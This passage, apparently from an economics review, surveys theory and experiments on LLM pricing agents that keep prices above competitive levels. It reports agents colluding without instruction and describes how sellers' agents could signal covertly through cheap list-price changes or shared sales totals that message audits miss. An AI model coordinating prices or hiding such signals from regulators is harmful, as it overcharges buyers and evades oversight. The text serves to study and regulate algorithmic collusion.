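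This removes one route to high prices for agents that cannot exchange messages, but how much that matters depends on the market. At the δ of 0.95 that experimenters usually set, the bound excludes prices that stay close to 1.92 only if η is below about 1%. In the 20-customer market, a cut to 1.66 gives an η of 54%, so the bound excludes nothing. The sellers' sales there also move in opposite directions, which is not the pattern that makes the reports so informative. Awaya and Krishna's result applies best where large shared swings in demand hide the effect of a price cut.

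Messages between sellers can also deter only so much cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that holds for both public and private signals. A seller's gain from cheating can be no larger than the square root of the product of three quantities: δ/(1 − δ), a measure of how detectable the cheating is, and the variance of the seller's equilibrium profit. Wolitzky explains that the limit holds even if a mediator collects all the signals and tells each seller what to do. The variance matters because, as in Green and Porter's model, noisy signals make some price wars unavoidable.

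### What "no shared channel" has to exclude

Two agents with no messaging link may still be able to report to each other through list prices, which many firms publish even though they negotiate discounts. If few customers pay the list price, changing it costs almost nothing, so an agent could raise it by a few pence after every month of low sales. A rival that tracked list prices could learn to read the increase as an unverifiable report of the kind in Awaya and Krishna's model. The agents would still have to arrive at a common code, but an audit limited to messages between their servers would miss these reports.

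Sellers can also get information from a third party. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, consider a trade association that publishes accurate total sales but nothing about individual firms. Competition authorities usually allow this because they reason that a total doesn't reveal who cut prices. They identify circumstances in which sellers earn low profits in every equilibrium without the total, but close to monopoly profits in some equilibrium with it. Total sales usually vary much less than each firm's own, so a jump in the total is strong evidence that somebody cut prices. False alarms are therefore rare, and sellers can use price wars to punish everyone without losing much profit to mistaken ones.

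In a market with only two sellers, a published sales total reveals each seller's sales to the other, because each can subtract its own sales from the total. Awaya and Krishna note that Japan's competition authority refused to let two titanium sponge producers exchange even totals for this reason. A data vendor that sends the total for such a market to both sellers' pricing agents likewise lets each agent calculate the other's sales.

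Sales reports can help sellers collude even when the true figures come out later. Spector (2020) shows in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* that firms can use unverified sales figures to shift market share back after an unexpected swing, so they need fewer price wars. An agent that passes its client's sales figures to a shared dashboard could help firms do this.

A shared pricing service can help sellers collude by limiting what they know about demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies a service that knows current demand when its clients do not, and chooses what to tell them so as to maximise their collusive profit. Prices are public in this model, so sellers can detect undercutting without the service. The service helps because sellers are most tempted to undercut when demand is high. In the basic version with identical products, it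 reveals the level of demand below some cutoff. Above the cutoff, it tells clients only that demand is high and recommends the same price whatever the exact level, so they can't tell when undercutting would be most profitable. The same idea underlies concerns about rental-pricing software.

Ruling out messages, shared memory and pooled client data is therefore not enough to make monitoring private. The agents must also have no common source of market totals or selected demand data, and no public price that they could change at little cost as a signal. If any of these exists, the market may be closer to public monitoring even though its quotes are private.

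Having many sellers can make it harder to keep prices above the competitive level. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman show that when signals reveal very little about any one player and the discount factor δ is fixed, every equilibrium stays close to one-round equilibrium play. They argue that such signals arise naturally when no single seller has much effect on the others.

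### When more information hurts a cartel

Some cartels have deliberately hidden their members' figures from one another. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes a graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. This is puzzling if better monitoring always helps collusion. It does when signals are public and market conditions are observable, because firms can always agree to respond to a less precise version of what they all see. This reasoning doesn't extend to private information, because nobody can make a firm ignore what it alone knows.

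Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of better information. It helps a cartel detect cheating, helps it set the right collusive price, and helps a cheating firm choose where and how to cheat. They prove that more information makes full collusion harder when only the third effect is present. This condition holds in their main case, where each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others. A firm can tell when a rival has entered its home market, and it needs no data from other markets to set its own price.

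In one of their examples, ten firms sell in ten markets. Demand in each market is either 3 − p or 4 − p, and stays the same from one period to the next 90% of the time. It costs a firm 1 per unit to supply a market other than its own. The home firm charges 1.55 when demand was last low and 1.95 when it was last high. A cheating firm that doesn't know which price applies does best to undercut 1.55, for an expected gain of 1.07 per market. If it has seen everyone's prices and sales, it can undercut 1.95 where demand was last high, which raises the expected gain to 1.35. Firms therefore have to be more patient to keep the agreement when they can see each other's prices and sales.

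Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, report similar behaviour in a real bidding ring. When the ring feared defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members meant to lose. A member that wanted to undercut the winner then had to guess how low to bid, and might still lose the contract.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result mainly concerns sellers that divide up customers or regions. They note that full transparency is best for a cartel when sellers of differentiated products compete on price with linear demand. The example market differs from that case only in the shape of its demand curve, so hiding rivals' prices there is more likely to hinder collusion than to help it. For agents that quote to separate groups of customers, a regulator would first need to know whether each seller can already tell when a rival takes one of its customers. If it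 can, withholding further data would do little to stop it from punishing the rival and might remove a temptation to compete.

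## What LLM agents charge when they can see each other's prices

When every agent's prompt lists its rivals' past prices, the agents don't have to infer those prices from noisy or private evidence. Grim trigger then lets patient sellers in the example market sustain any price between 1.47 and about 2.35. That range is too wide to be much of a prediction, so experiments are needed to find the price LLM agents reach.

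### Two versions of one instruction

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market, since testing a model that can't price well alone reveals little about competition. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Llama 2 never found it. They then ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods and averaged the results over the last 50.

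Each pair used one of two prompts, with 21 runs per prompt. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting prompt" instead invited risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

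With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69. Each seller earned 28.6 per 100 potential customers, a little over halfway from the competitive profit of 22.3 to the monopoly profit of 33.7. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

The gap seems to arise because the undercutting prompt draws agents' attention to a fact about demand that they already know and the profit prompt leaves out. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20.

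Wording had an even larger effect in an auction. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

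Fish and colleagues also varied the pricing market in three ways, and prices stayed above the competitive level each time:

- They added random shocks to demand. The shocks were small enough to move the competitive and monopoly prices by less than 0.1%, and the agents still saw each other's exact prices, so this is not a test of the noisy monitoring discussed earlier.
- They made one product better than the other. The better product sold at a higher price and earned more.
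- They paired an agent using the profit prompt with one using the undercutting prompt. The undercutting agent charged less and earned more than its rival, and the other agent priced lower than it did against a copy of itself.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

Other researchers have since run the same protocol on newer or cheaper models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model. Tran and Yu used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-5.2, which Fish and colleagues had also tested in February 2026. The table gives average prices in the two-seller market, with Tran and Yu's converted from a price index.

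| Model and study | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Periods per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Fish and colleagues | higher than 1.69, some runs above 1.92 | 1.69 | 300 |
| GPT-5.2, Fish and colleagues | 1.79 | not run | 300 |
| GPT-5.2, Tran and Yu | 2.03 | not run | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra | 1.73 | 1.40 | 300 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Tran and Yu | 1.53 | 1.52 | 150 |

The effect of the prompt replicated with DeepSeek-V3.1, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not. With the undercutting prompt, its average price was below the competitive price of 1.47. Even with the profit prompt, only about 5% of all its runs went above the monopoly price.

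The gpt-oss-20b agents charged only about 4% more than the competitive price with the profit prompt and 3% more with the undercutting prompt. Incompetence is probably not the reason, because this model had passed a stricter test than the monopoly one. When Tran and Yu put it against a rival that always charged 1.92, it found the best reply of 1.66. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, failed that test and often copied the rival's price. A monopoly test cannot detect this failure because there is no rival to copy, yet two agents that copy each other could easily stay at a high price without reasoning about retaliation.

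High prices are therefore common but not universal among LLM agents that see each other's prices. Fish and colleagues report that their follow-up work, EconEvals, found this tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

### The disagreement over GPT-5.2

From their GPT-5.2 runs, Fish and colleagues conclude that the model still shows algorithmic collusion, in their broad sense of supracompetitive outcomes that nobody designed. Tran and Yu used the same model, the same prompt and the same high reasoning setting, and conclude that it rarely reaches a cartel. Their eight sessions ended in very different places:

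- two settled at cartel-like prices, one of them at 1.81;
- one settled at about 2.56, where each seller earns roughly 40% less than under competition;
- one had sellers charging clearly different prices;
- two settled low;
- two still had falling prices when the run stopped at period 100.

The two studies' averages differ less than their conclusions. The mean price in these sessions was 2.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.70 to 2.35, compared with 1.79 in Fish and colleagues' study. Mean profit was 14% above the competitive level, with an interval from 13% below to 41% above, compared with 22% above in Fish and colleagues' study. Both of their averages fall well inside these intervals, so eight sessions are too few to show that price or profit levels differ between the studies.

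The original averages probably combine a similar mixture of outcomes. If both sellers had charged the mean price of 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5 per 100 potential customers. They earned 27.2 on average, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between sellers or over time. The median price was lower than the mean, at 1.72, which suggests that a few runs with very high prices raised the mean. The mean is therefore a poor guide to what any particular pair of GPT-5.2 agents will charge.

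Run length probably explains part of the difference in price. GPT-5.2 agents started with high prices and lowered them slowly. Tran and Yu measured prices over periods 51 to 100, while Fish and colleagues measured them over periods 251 to 300. The prompt shows the last 100 periods, so agents in the shorter runs could also see their early price experiments throughout. A firm that reprices every hour would reach period 300 in less than two weeks, so its customers would mostly pay the later prices, for which the longer runs are the better guide. Neither study shows what happens after several thousand periods.

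The studies also handled currency differently. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 only with a unit cost of 1, while Fish and colleagues split their runs equally among costs of 1, 3.2 and 10.

### Prices that depend on the currency unit

Suppose every money amount in the example market is multiplied by ten, as if the sellers had switched to a currency worth a tenth as much. The cost becomes 10, the competitive price 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. Nothing has changed economically, so in any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, the sellers would multiply their prices by ten.

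Many language models behave differently. Tran and Yu tested six open models with their own shorter prompt, which shows 30 past periods. The prices below are converted from their index, and the last column is divided by ten to make it comparable.

| Model | Average price, cost of 1 | Average price, cost of 10 (divided by 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.91 | 1.59 |
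| Phi-4 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.81 | 1.51 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.59 | 1.39 |

At a cost of 1, Phi-4 agents seem to price most of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. At a cost of 10, they price slightly below the competitive level. Only Qwen3-4B's prices barely changed relative to these benchmarks. A model that adds a familiar-looking markup to its cost could produce this pattern. A markup of 0.50 gives a price of 1.50 at a cost of 1, which is close to the competitive price, but 10.50 at a cost of 10, which is far below the competitive price at that cost.

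This is a serious problem for any study that runs one currency unit and compares the result with the monopoly price. It seems less serious for Fish and colleagues' protocol, which averaged over three units for this reason. Garra compared the same three units with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found no significant difference, but had only seven runs for each unit and prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, a cost of 10 raised the comparable price only from 1.53 to 1.58.

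### Identical products

If both sellers in the example market charge 1.80, the best price cut raises a seller's profit by only 11% for one round, and an agent might not notice that in a record of past sales. With identical products, even the smallest possible cut almost doubles a seller's profit.

Bichler and colleagues first ran seven conventional learning programs against one another in such a market. Prices mostly ended close to cost, as theory predicts for one-round competition. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a program called UCB. UCB favours options it has tried less often, and two copies of it kept prices near the ceiling.

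LLM agents built like those of Fish and colleagues, which read the raw record and post one price each period, kept prices well above cost in the same market. This is stronger evidence than the same result with differentiated products, because passing up a chance to double one's profit is harder to explain by inattention. But the agents may never have tried a small price cut, or they may have expected a response that would not have come.

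However, seeing rivals' prices was not enough to keep prices up. Bichler and colleagues also tested a version of their summary-reading agents that could see each other's prices and chose new price probabilities every 50 periods. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Bichler and colleagues suggest that the summary leads agents to look for whichever prices have recently been profitable. An agent that tries a high price before its rival does records a poor profit and makes that price less likely next time. An agent that reads the raw record can follow its rival's prices over time, which makes a shared high price easier to recognise and keep.

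### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion among DeepSeek agents. Their percentages, which fall to 3% for five sellers, compare every market with the two-seller competitive price. The table below instead uses each market's own benchmarks, so the last column is 0% at that market's competitive price and 100% at its monopoly price.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Above that market's competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly |
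|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

The five-seller figure is a low estimate because, for runs that never meet the convergence rule, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price that any seller charged in period 1,000, averaged over the runs. The rule is also harder to meet with more sellers, because every pair of prices must stay close together, and five sellers make ten pairs while two make only one. When a run fails the rule, its agents did not agree on a price, but they did not necessarily compete.

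With the right benchmarks, the four-seller market is about as far above its competitive price as the two-seller market, and the five-seller market is also clearly above its own. If all five sellers charged 1.51, each would earn about 62% more than under competition, compared with 47% more for two sellers charging 1.80. Because competition between five sellers leaves little profit, even a modest overcharge raises it by a large percentage.

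Buyers still gain from extra sellers, paying 1.51 instead of 1.80. But more than half of that fall, 0.16 of 0.29, is the drop in the competitive price that should happen even without collusion. So the experiment supports a weaker claim than Keppo and colleagues make. Going from three sellers to five brought prices closer to the competitive level, but they stayed above it. Agents with more rivals also took longer to settle or did not settle.

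The three-seller result is the strangest, because any one agent could have cut its price from 2.00 to about 1.62 and raised its profit for that round by half. The agents may have chosen 2.00 because it maximizes their joint profit, or because it is a round number and exactly twice the cost. The small models that Tran and Yu trained against scripted rivals often settled on twice their cost in the two-seller market, even though that price is above the monopoly level there. Rerunning the three-seller market with a cost of 3.2 would help distinguish these explanations.

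### Warnings, penalties and an uncooperative seller

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is barely above cost and far below the competitive price of 1.47, and it leaves each seller with about a tenth of its competitive profit. The agents seem to have taken the instruction to mean that they should not make money. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little reason to add such an instruction, and that a regulator might be unable to check for it.

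Garra tried a milder warning with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit prompt, telling the agents that the market was monitored. This lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs stayed above the competitive price.

Simulated damages lowered prices more, to an average of 1.51. In each period, a program compared the market price with the competitive and monopoly benchmarks and set a probability of detection that rose with the overcharge. It then multiplied this probability by each seller's accumulated overcharges and deducted the result from the profit shown to the agent. Garra did not tell the agents about the scheme and found no clear sign in their notes that they had inferred it. Their profit figures showed only that high prices earned less than before. By the end of the runs, the deductions took only about 5% of profit. A real authority would find the scheme harder to run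 because it would first have to estimate the competitive price.

With seven runs per condition, the ranking of these measures is tentative. Changing the prompt lowered the price more than either measure did. In the same market without regulation, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.40, 0.33 less than agents with the profit prompt. The damages lowered the price by 0.22 and the warning by 0.15.

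In the last treatment, Garra added a third seller that set a random price around 1.47 in every period. LLM agents with the profit prompt charged 1.33, below the competitive price of about 1.38 for two agents facing such a rival. The three LLM agents of Keppo and colleagues charged 2.00. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a third LLM agent can perhaps be persuaded to follow a high price or deterred from undercutting one, unlike a seller that prices at random.

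## What changes when LLM agents cannot see rivals' prices

If pricing agents keep prices high by watching each other and punishing price cuts, hiding rivals' prices from them should stop it. When two research groups hid rivals' prices from LLM agents, the agents' prices usually fell, but rarely all the way to the competitive level. Punishment explains only part of this pattern.

### One seller without the rival's prices

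Keppo and colleagues paired two patient agents, both with a δ of 0.95 in their prompts. One saw its own past prices, sales and profits, as well as its rival's past prices. The other, the blind seller, saw only its own data. They ran the pairing ten times with the DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Both see rival prices | One seller is blind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.80 (+22%) | 1.58 (+7%) |
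| GPT-5-mini | 2.31 (+57%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| GPT-5-mini, told to avoid collusion | 1.04 (−29%) | 1.44 (−2%) |

The percentages compare each average price with the competitive price of 1.47. The DeepSeek result varied little across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The pairs also settled sooner, after an average of 151 rounds instead of 195.

When one of the two GPT-5-mini sellers could not see its rival's prices, the price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, still above the monopoly price of 1.92. Each seller earns about 0.240 per potential customer when both charge 2.31, and about 0.318 when both charge 2.09. Hiding prices from one seller therefore probably raised the pair's profits by about a third, because it brought the price closer to the most profitable level. When the prompt also told the agents to avoid collusion, hiding prices from one of them raised the price from barely above cost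 to almost the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that limiting access to competitors' data could help curb collusion. They link this to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a maker of rental-pricing software, over its use of landlords' non-public data. The DeepSeek runs support that conclusion better than the GPT-5-mini runs. In both sets of runs, though, at least one seller could see its rival's prices, whereas a general ban on sharing data would prevent both from doing so.

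### What a seller's own sales reveal

If a blind seller detects nothing, the detection probability ρ in the model of Keppo and colleagues is zero. Punishment then cannot deter the informed seller, so collusion should vanish and the price should drop to 1.47.

But a seller that can't see its rival's price still sees its own sales, which depend on that price. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one makes the most profitable cut, to 1.66. The other's sales drop from about 36 per 100 potential customers to 22. Demand in this market never shifts at random, so if a seller's sales drop while its own price stays the same, its rival must have changed its price.

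A seller that knows the demand formula can even work out the rival's exact price. Write f for exp((2 − p)/0.25) at the seller's own price p, and q for its share of potential customers. The rival's price is then

2 − 0.25 × ln( f × (1/q − 1) − 1 ).

For an agent with a price of 1.92 and a share of 22%, the formula gives a rival price of 1.66. The agents do not have the formula, but they could still notice that they are suddenly selling less at the same price. If one agent cuts its price by a penny from the monopoly level, its rival loses about half a sale per 100 potential customers, which would show up in a sales record with two decimals.

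Agents can therefore detect a rival's price cuts without seeing its price. If they used their own sales to do this, ρ would be 1 for both sellers, the critical δ would still be 0.39, and two agents with a δ of 0.95 could keep charging 1.80. The DeepSeek average of 1.58 lies between 1.80 and the 1.47 expected if the blind seller detects no cuts.

### A fixed price and a best reply

One DeepSeek run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail suggests a simpler explanation. The blind seller chose 1.60 in the second round and stayed there, explaining that it preferred to be cautious without data on its rival. The informed seller tried 1.65 in round 7, apparently to see whether the blind seller would follow, but it did not. From round 41 the informed seller tested 1.55, noted that its rival always charged 1.60, and settled on 1.55.

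Against a rival fixed at 1.60, the most profitable price in a single round is about 1.53. A seller that charges 1.55 earns 0.277 per potential customer, within 0.2% of the maximum. The informed seller was therefore close to its best reply, which explains why it didn't cut its price further without assuming any threat of punishment.

The blind seller's behaviour is harder to explain as profit maximisation. It could have earned about 3% more in a single round by cutting its price from 1.60 to 1.51. It may have overlooked so small a gain or held back to avoid a price war, though the reasons it gave suggest it was simply being cautious. At 1.60 it still earned 0.248 a round, more than the 0.223 it would have earned under full competition.

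The blind seller could have detected both of its rival's moves from its own sales. At a steady 1.60, it would sell to 45 of every 100 potential customers if the rival also charged 1.60, to 49 if the rival charged 1.65, and to 41 if the rival charged 1.55. Yet it kept its price both after the rival's offer to raise prices and after the later cut. So its effective ρ was close to zero because it didn't act on the information, not because the information was missing. Replacing the blind agent with a script that always charges 1.60 would be a simple way to test this interpretation. If the informed agent behaved the same way, the blind agent's capacity to detect and punish had not affected the outcome.

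This explanation does not apply to GPT-5-mini. Its pairs met the convergence rule, which requires the two prices to stay within 5% of each other, so both sellers must have charged roughly 2.09. The informed seller's best reply to that price was about 1.71, which would have raised its profit for the round by about 45%. Either it expected its rival to respond to a price cut, or it never found the better price.

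### Both sellers blind

Bichler and colleagues tested the missing case, in which neither agent sees the other's price. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the example market, with a version of Fish and colleagues' prompt, and changed one part of the set-up at a time. They ran each condition five times, and each agent made 300 decisions per run. A run lasted 300 periods if the agents decided every period, and 15,000 if they decided every 50 periods.

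They also tried replacing the raw record with a summary. For each price the agent has charged, the summary lists the number of periods at that price, average sales, average profit, the most recent profit and the trend. When rival prices are visible, it also lists the rival's average price over those periods. Testing both formats with rival prices visible and hidden gives four combinations, which separate the effect of the format from the effect of seeing rival prices.

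| Average price charged | Rival's price shown | Rival's price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw period-by-period record | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Summary for each price | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Within each row, only the visibility of rivals' prices changes. Hiding them lowered the average price by 0.18 with the raw record and by 0.10 with the summary. Even the lowest average, 1.61, is about 9% above the competitive price.

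The 0.18 drop is uncertain. The five runs with hidden prices and a raw record ranged from about 1.59 to 1.89, while the control runs, with visible prices, ranged from 1.89 to 1.93. At least one pair with hidden prices priced about as high as the lowest control pair. The agents with hidden prices also hadn't settled on stable prices. They used 69 different prices on average in the last 100 periods, more than in any other condition, so longer runs might produce a different result. On average, these pairs earned about 65% as much profit above the competitive level as the control pairs did.

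If the agents had used their own sales to detect price cuts, hiding prices should have made no difference. If they could not detect cuts at all, every run should have ended near 1.47. One possible reason for the mixed outcome is that a visible price both reveals cuts and gives the other agent a number to copy. An agent can detect cuts from its own sales, but it cannot work out the rival's price from them unless it knows the demand formula. Two agents that cannot see each other's prices may therefore find it hard to settle on a common high price, even if each would notice being undercut.

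The agents' written notes fit this account loosely. Bichler and colleagues searched them for phrases about the rival, such as its likely response or the risk of a price war. These appeared in 98% of notes in the control runs and in 45% when only the rival's price was hidden, so many agents were evidently still thinking about the rival. With summaries and hidden prices together, the share fell to 6% among agents that posted one price from a fixed list, and their notes dealt mostly with which of their own prices had worked. However, a keyword count measures only wording, and an agent's notes may not reflect what drives its prices.

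The summary lowered prices as much as hiding rivals' prices did, and prices in all five runs with it fell below the control range. In the terms of the folk theorem, the summary also makes monitoring less precise, but it does so by removing the order of events. If a rival cuts from 1.92 to 1.66 in one of the 50 periods in which the agent charged a certain price, the rival's average price in that row falls by only about half a penny. The most recent profit would still fall sharply, so an agent that read the summary carefully could notice a new cut, but it would be hard to tell who moved first. Shortening the raw record to five periods did not lower prices, which agrees with the theory because a short record in the right order is enough for grim trigger.

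Results from the identical-products market are less informative about visibility. There, pairs of agents that read summaries and chose new price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods ended at 0.113, just above the unit cost of 0.10. In their overview, Bichler and colleagues describe the 50-period agents as able to see rival prices, but in their detailed comparison they state that neither version could. The low prices are therefore not evidence that LLM agents compete when they see each other's prices. They are weak evidence that hiding prices causes competition, because the experiment introduced the summaries, price probabilities and slower schedule at the same time as it hid prices.

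In the example market, what agents saw affected their prices much more than how they expressed them. Agents that saw summaries instead of the raw record, could not see rivals' prices, and posted one price every period charged 1.61 on average. When they chose price probabilities instead, the average fell to 1.59, and when they could revise those probabilities only every 50 periods, it fell to 1.53. Agents that chose probabilities but still saw the raw record and rivals' prices stayed at the monopoly level.

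### One agent sets a high price and another undercuts it

Hiding prices has a different effect when the two agents are built differently. Bichler and colleagues tested such pairs in the identical-products market, where no customer pays more than 0.36. In each pair, one agent always saw the raw record, including its rival's prices. The other read summaries and either posted a price or chose price probabilities each period. The table gives the lowest price offered, averaged over the last 100 of 300 periods.

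| Rivals of the raw-record agent | Rivals also see prices | Rivals are blind |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that chooses probabilities | 0.356 | 0.260 |
| One agent that posts a price | 0.279 | 0.254 |
| Two agents that choose probabilities | 0.118 | 0.112 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so only the largest difference deserves much attention. In that pairing, when prices were visible, the raw-record agent charged the maximum of 0.36 in all of the last 100 periods. The other agent matched that price in two thirds of them and undercut it by 0.013 in the rest, taking all the customers whenever it did. The raw-record agent never responded to being undercut, and the other agent earned 66% of the profits.

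When the probability-choosing agent could not see its rival's prices, it could no longer deliberately set its own just below them. It learned from its own sales that fairly high prices still attracted customers, and raised its price towards the raw-record agent's from below. The raw-record agent then cut its price for a while to win customers back before returning to a high price, and the cycle repeated. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one agent keeps its price high and the other profits by undercutting it. The agent that could not see prices charged less than its rival in about three quarters of the late periods and earned 71% of the profits.

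When the agent could not see its rival's price, the market price fell by 0.096, but buyers still paid more than twice the cost. The agent also earned a larger share than it had when it could see that price. The raw-record agent in the visible-price run, like the blind DeepSeek seller, kept its price when its rival undercut it. In both cases, a seller that charges a high price and doesn't retaliate when undercut can keep the market above the competitive level, and the other seller can benefit without seeing its rival's price.

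### Noise and delay

Sellers who cannot see rivals' prices would find it much harder to detect price cuts if their own sales also varied by chance. The experiments above had no such noise. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) ran the example market with DeepSeek-R1 agents and added noise to each seller's demand. The profit index barely changed, from 0.44 without noise to 0.46 with 50% noise. They conclude that noise does not prevent collusion.

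The agents' prompts still listed the rival's exact price, however, so the noise didn't impair monitoring. It only made it harder for an agent to learn how its own price affects its sales. Prices stayed high despite the noise, but this doesn't show how noise would affect agents that can't see rivals' prices.

The theory suggests that this amount of noise would not stop agents from keeping prices high, even if they could not see rivals' prices. Suppose 50% noise means that sales vary evenly between half and one and a half times their usual level. A seller at the monopoly price then sells to between 11 and 33 of every 100 potential customers if its rival cuts its price, and to between 18 and 55 if it does not, so sales below 18 prove that the rival cut its price.

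| Noise in sales | Profit index with visible prices | Chance that a blind seller gets proof of a cut | δ needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 100% | 0.39 |
| 15% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.39 |
| 35% | 0.45 | 63% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 34% | 0.66 |

The profit index comes from Riemer and colleagues, and the last two columns come from the demand formula and the condition for missed cuts. That condition assumes that both sellers know when a price war has begun, but a δ of 0.95 leaves a wide margin at every noise level in the table.

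Noise impairs monitoring in markets like Green and Porter's, which researchers already use to test simpler learning programs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a version in which demand switches randomly between two levels. Experimenters could put LLM agents into the same market with little change.

No published experiment appears to have delayed when LLM pricing agents see their rivals' prices. In the two closest conditions, Bichler and colleagues let agents see everything but allowed them to change their prices, or price probabilities, only every 50 periods. A price cut could then go unanswered for up to 50 periods, so sustaining the monopoly price would require a discount factor δ of at least 0.98 per period. Prices stayed at the monopoly level in both conditions. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the prompts gave no value for δ, and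 a patient seller's δ could easily exceed 0.98. Each seller also made only two decisions in the 100 periods counted in the result.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could run a better test by hiding each seller's price from the other, adding noise and delay separately, and working out beforehand which outcomes the theory allows in each case. They could use the example market with only three permitted prices: 1.92, 1.66 and 1.47. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 gains most by cutting to 1.66, so the restriction keeps the strongest temptation to undercut, and 1.47 is still the only equilibrium of a single round. The prompts would set δ at 0.80, because at 0.95 sellers can sustain the monopoly price even with an 18-round delay, and testing delay would need very long runs.

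The noise would come from the number of customers, because with one potential customer per round, a seller either makes a sale or does not. The delay would have to apply to the sales figures as well as the rival's prices, because prompt and exact sales figures would immediately reveal a price cut.

The table shows the highest steady price that the threat of a price war could support.

| What each agent sees | Data arrive before the next round | Data arrive 20 rounds late |
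|---|---|---|
| Rival's price and exact average sales | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Rival's price, one potential customer per round | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Own exact average sales only | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Own sales only, one potential customer per round | 1.66 | 1.47 |

Sustaining a price of 1.92 requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.39, and sustaining 1.66 requires at least 0.06. If data arrive promptly and always reveal price cuts, a δ of 0.80 is well above both thresholds. If agents respond only 20 rounds after a cut, the thresholds apply to 0.80^20, or about 0.01, which is too low to sustain either price.

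In the last row, a seller charging 1.92 makes no sale in 64% of rounds if its rival also charges 1.92, and in 78% if the rival cuts to 1.66. A round without a sale is therefore only 1.23 times as likely after a cut, but sustaining the monopoly price requires a ratio of 1.65. Pooling several rounds of sales before responding wouldn't help, because at a δ of 0.80 the delay would weaken deterrence more than the better evidence would strengthen it. The middle price of 1.66 can be sustained because a cut to 1.47 gains so little that a ratio of 1.06 is enough, and the actual ratio is 1.26. These figures assume that both sellers know when a price war has started, which makes collusion easier.

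The theory sets only upper limits, so agents that charge less would not refute it. To give the high price a fair chance, each run could start with a record in which both sellers had charged 1.92 for 50 rounds. The experiment would then test whether a high price lasts, not whether the agents can find one. Three results would be especially informative:

- If prices stay at 1.92 with data 20 rounds late, the threat of punishment can't be what holds them up, provided the agents really act on the stated δ. A separate run with δ set to 0 would help to check that.
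- If prices fall when the rival's price is hidden but sales are exact, the agents are failing to read their own sales or miss having a price to copy. An extra condition could separate the two by telling each agent only whether its rival had undercut it.
- If prices fall only when hidden prices and noisy sales come together, the agents are behaving as the theory of imperfect monitoring predicts. The second row guards against a false positive here, because those agents face the same difficulty in learning from one customer at a time but can still see every cut.

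Five runs per condition would be too few. The spread among Bichler and colleagues' blind pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs, so ten runs would estimate an average price to within roughly 0.09, which is enough to distinguish 1.92 from 1.66 and 1.66 from 1.47.

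## Testing whether high prices are backed by punishment

Pricing agents can charge identical prices for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained two kinds of small language model and paired each with a copy of itself in the example market. Both kinds charged 2.00 in nearly every round and earned almost the same profit. Tran and Yu then made one seller in a pair of each kind cut its price to 1.80 for a single round. In the first pair, the other seller kept charging 2.00, and the cut raised the profit of the seller that made it. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut one round later, and the cut lowered that profit.

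The folk theorem's mechanism operates only in the second pair, where one agent punishes the other for undercutting. Neither pair's price record contained a price cut, so a researcher could distinguish the pairs only by forcing an agent to cut its price.

### How the deviation test works

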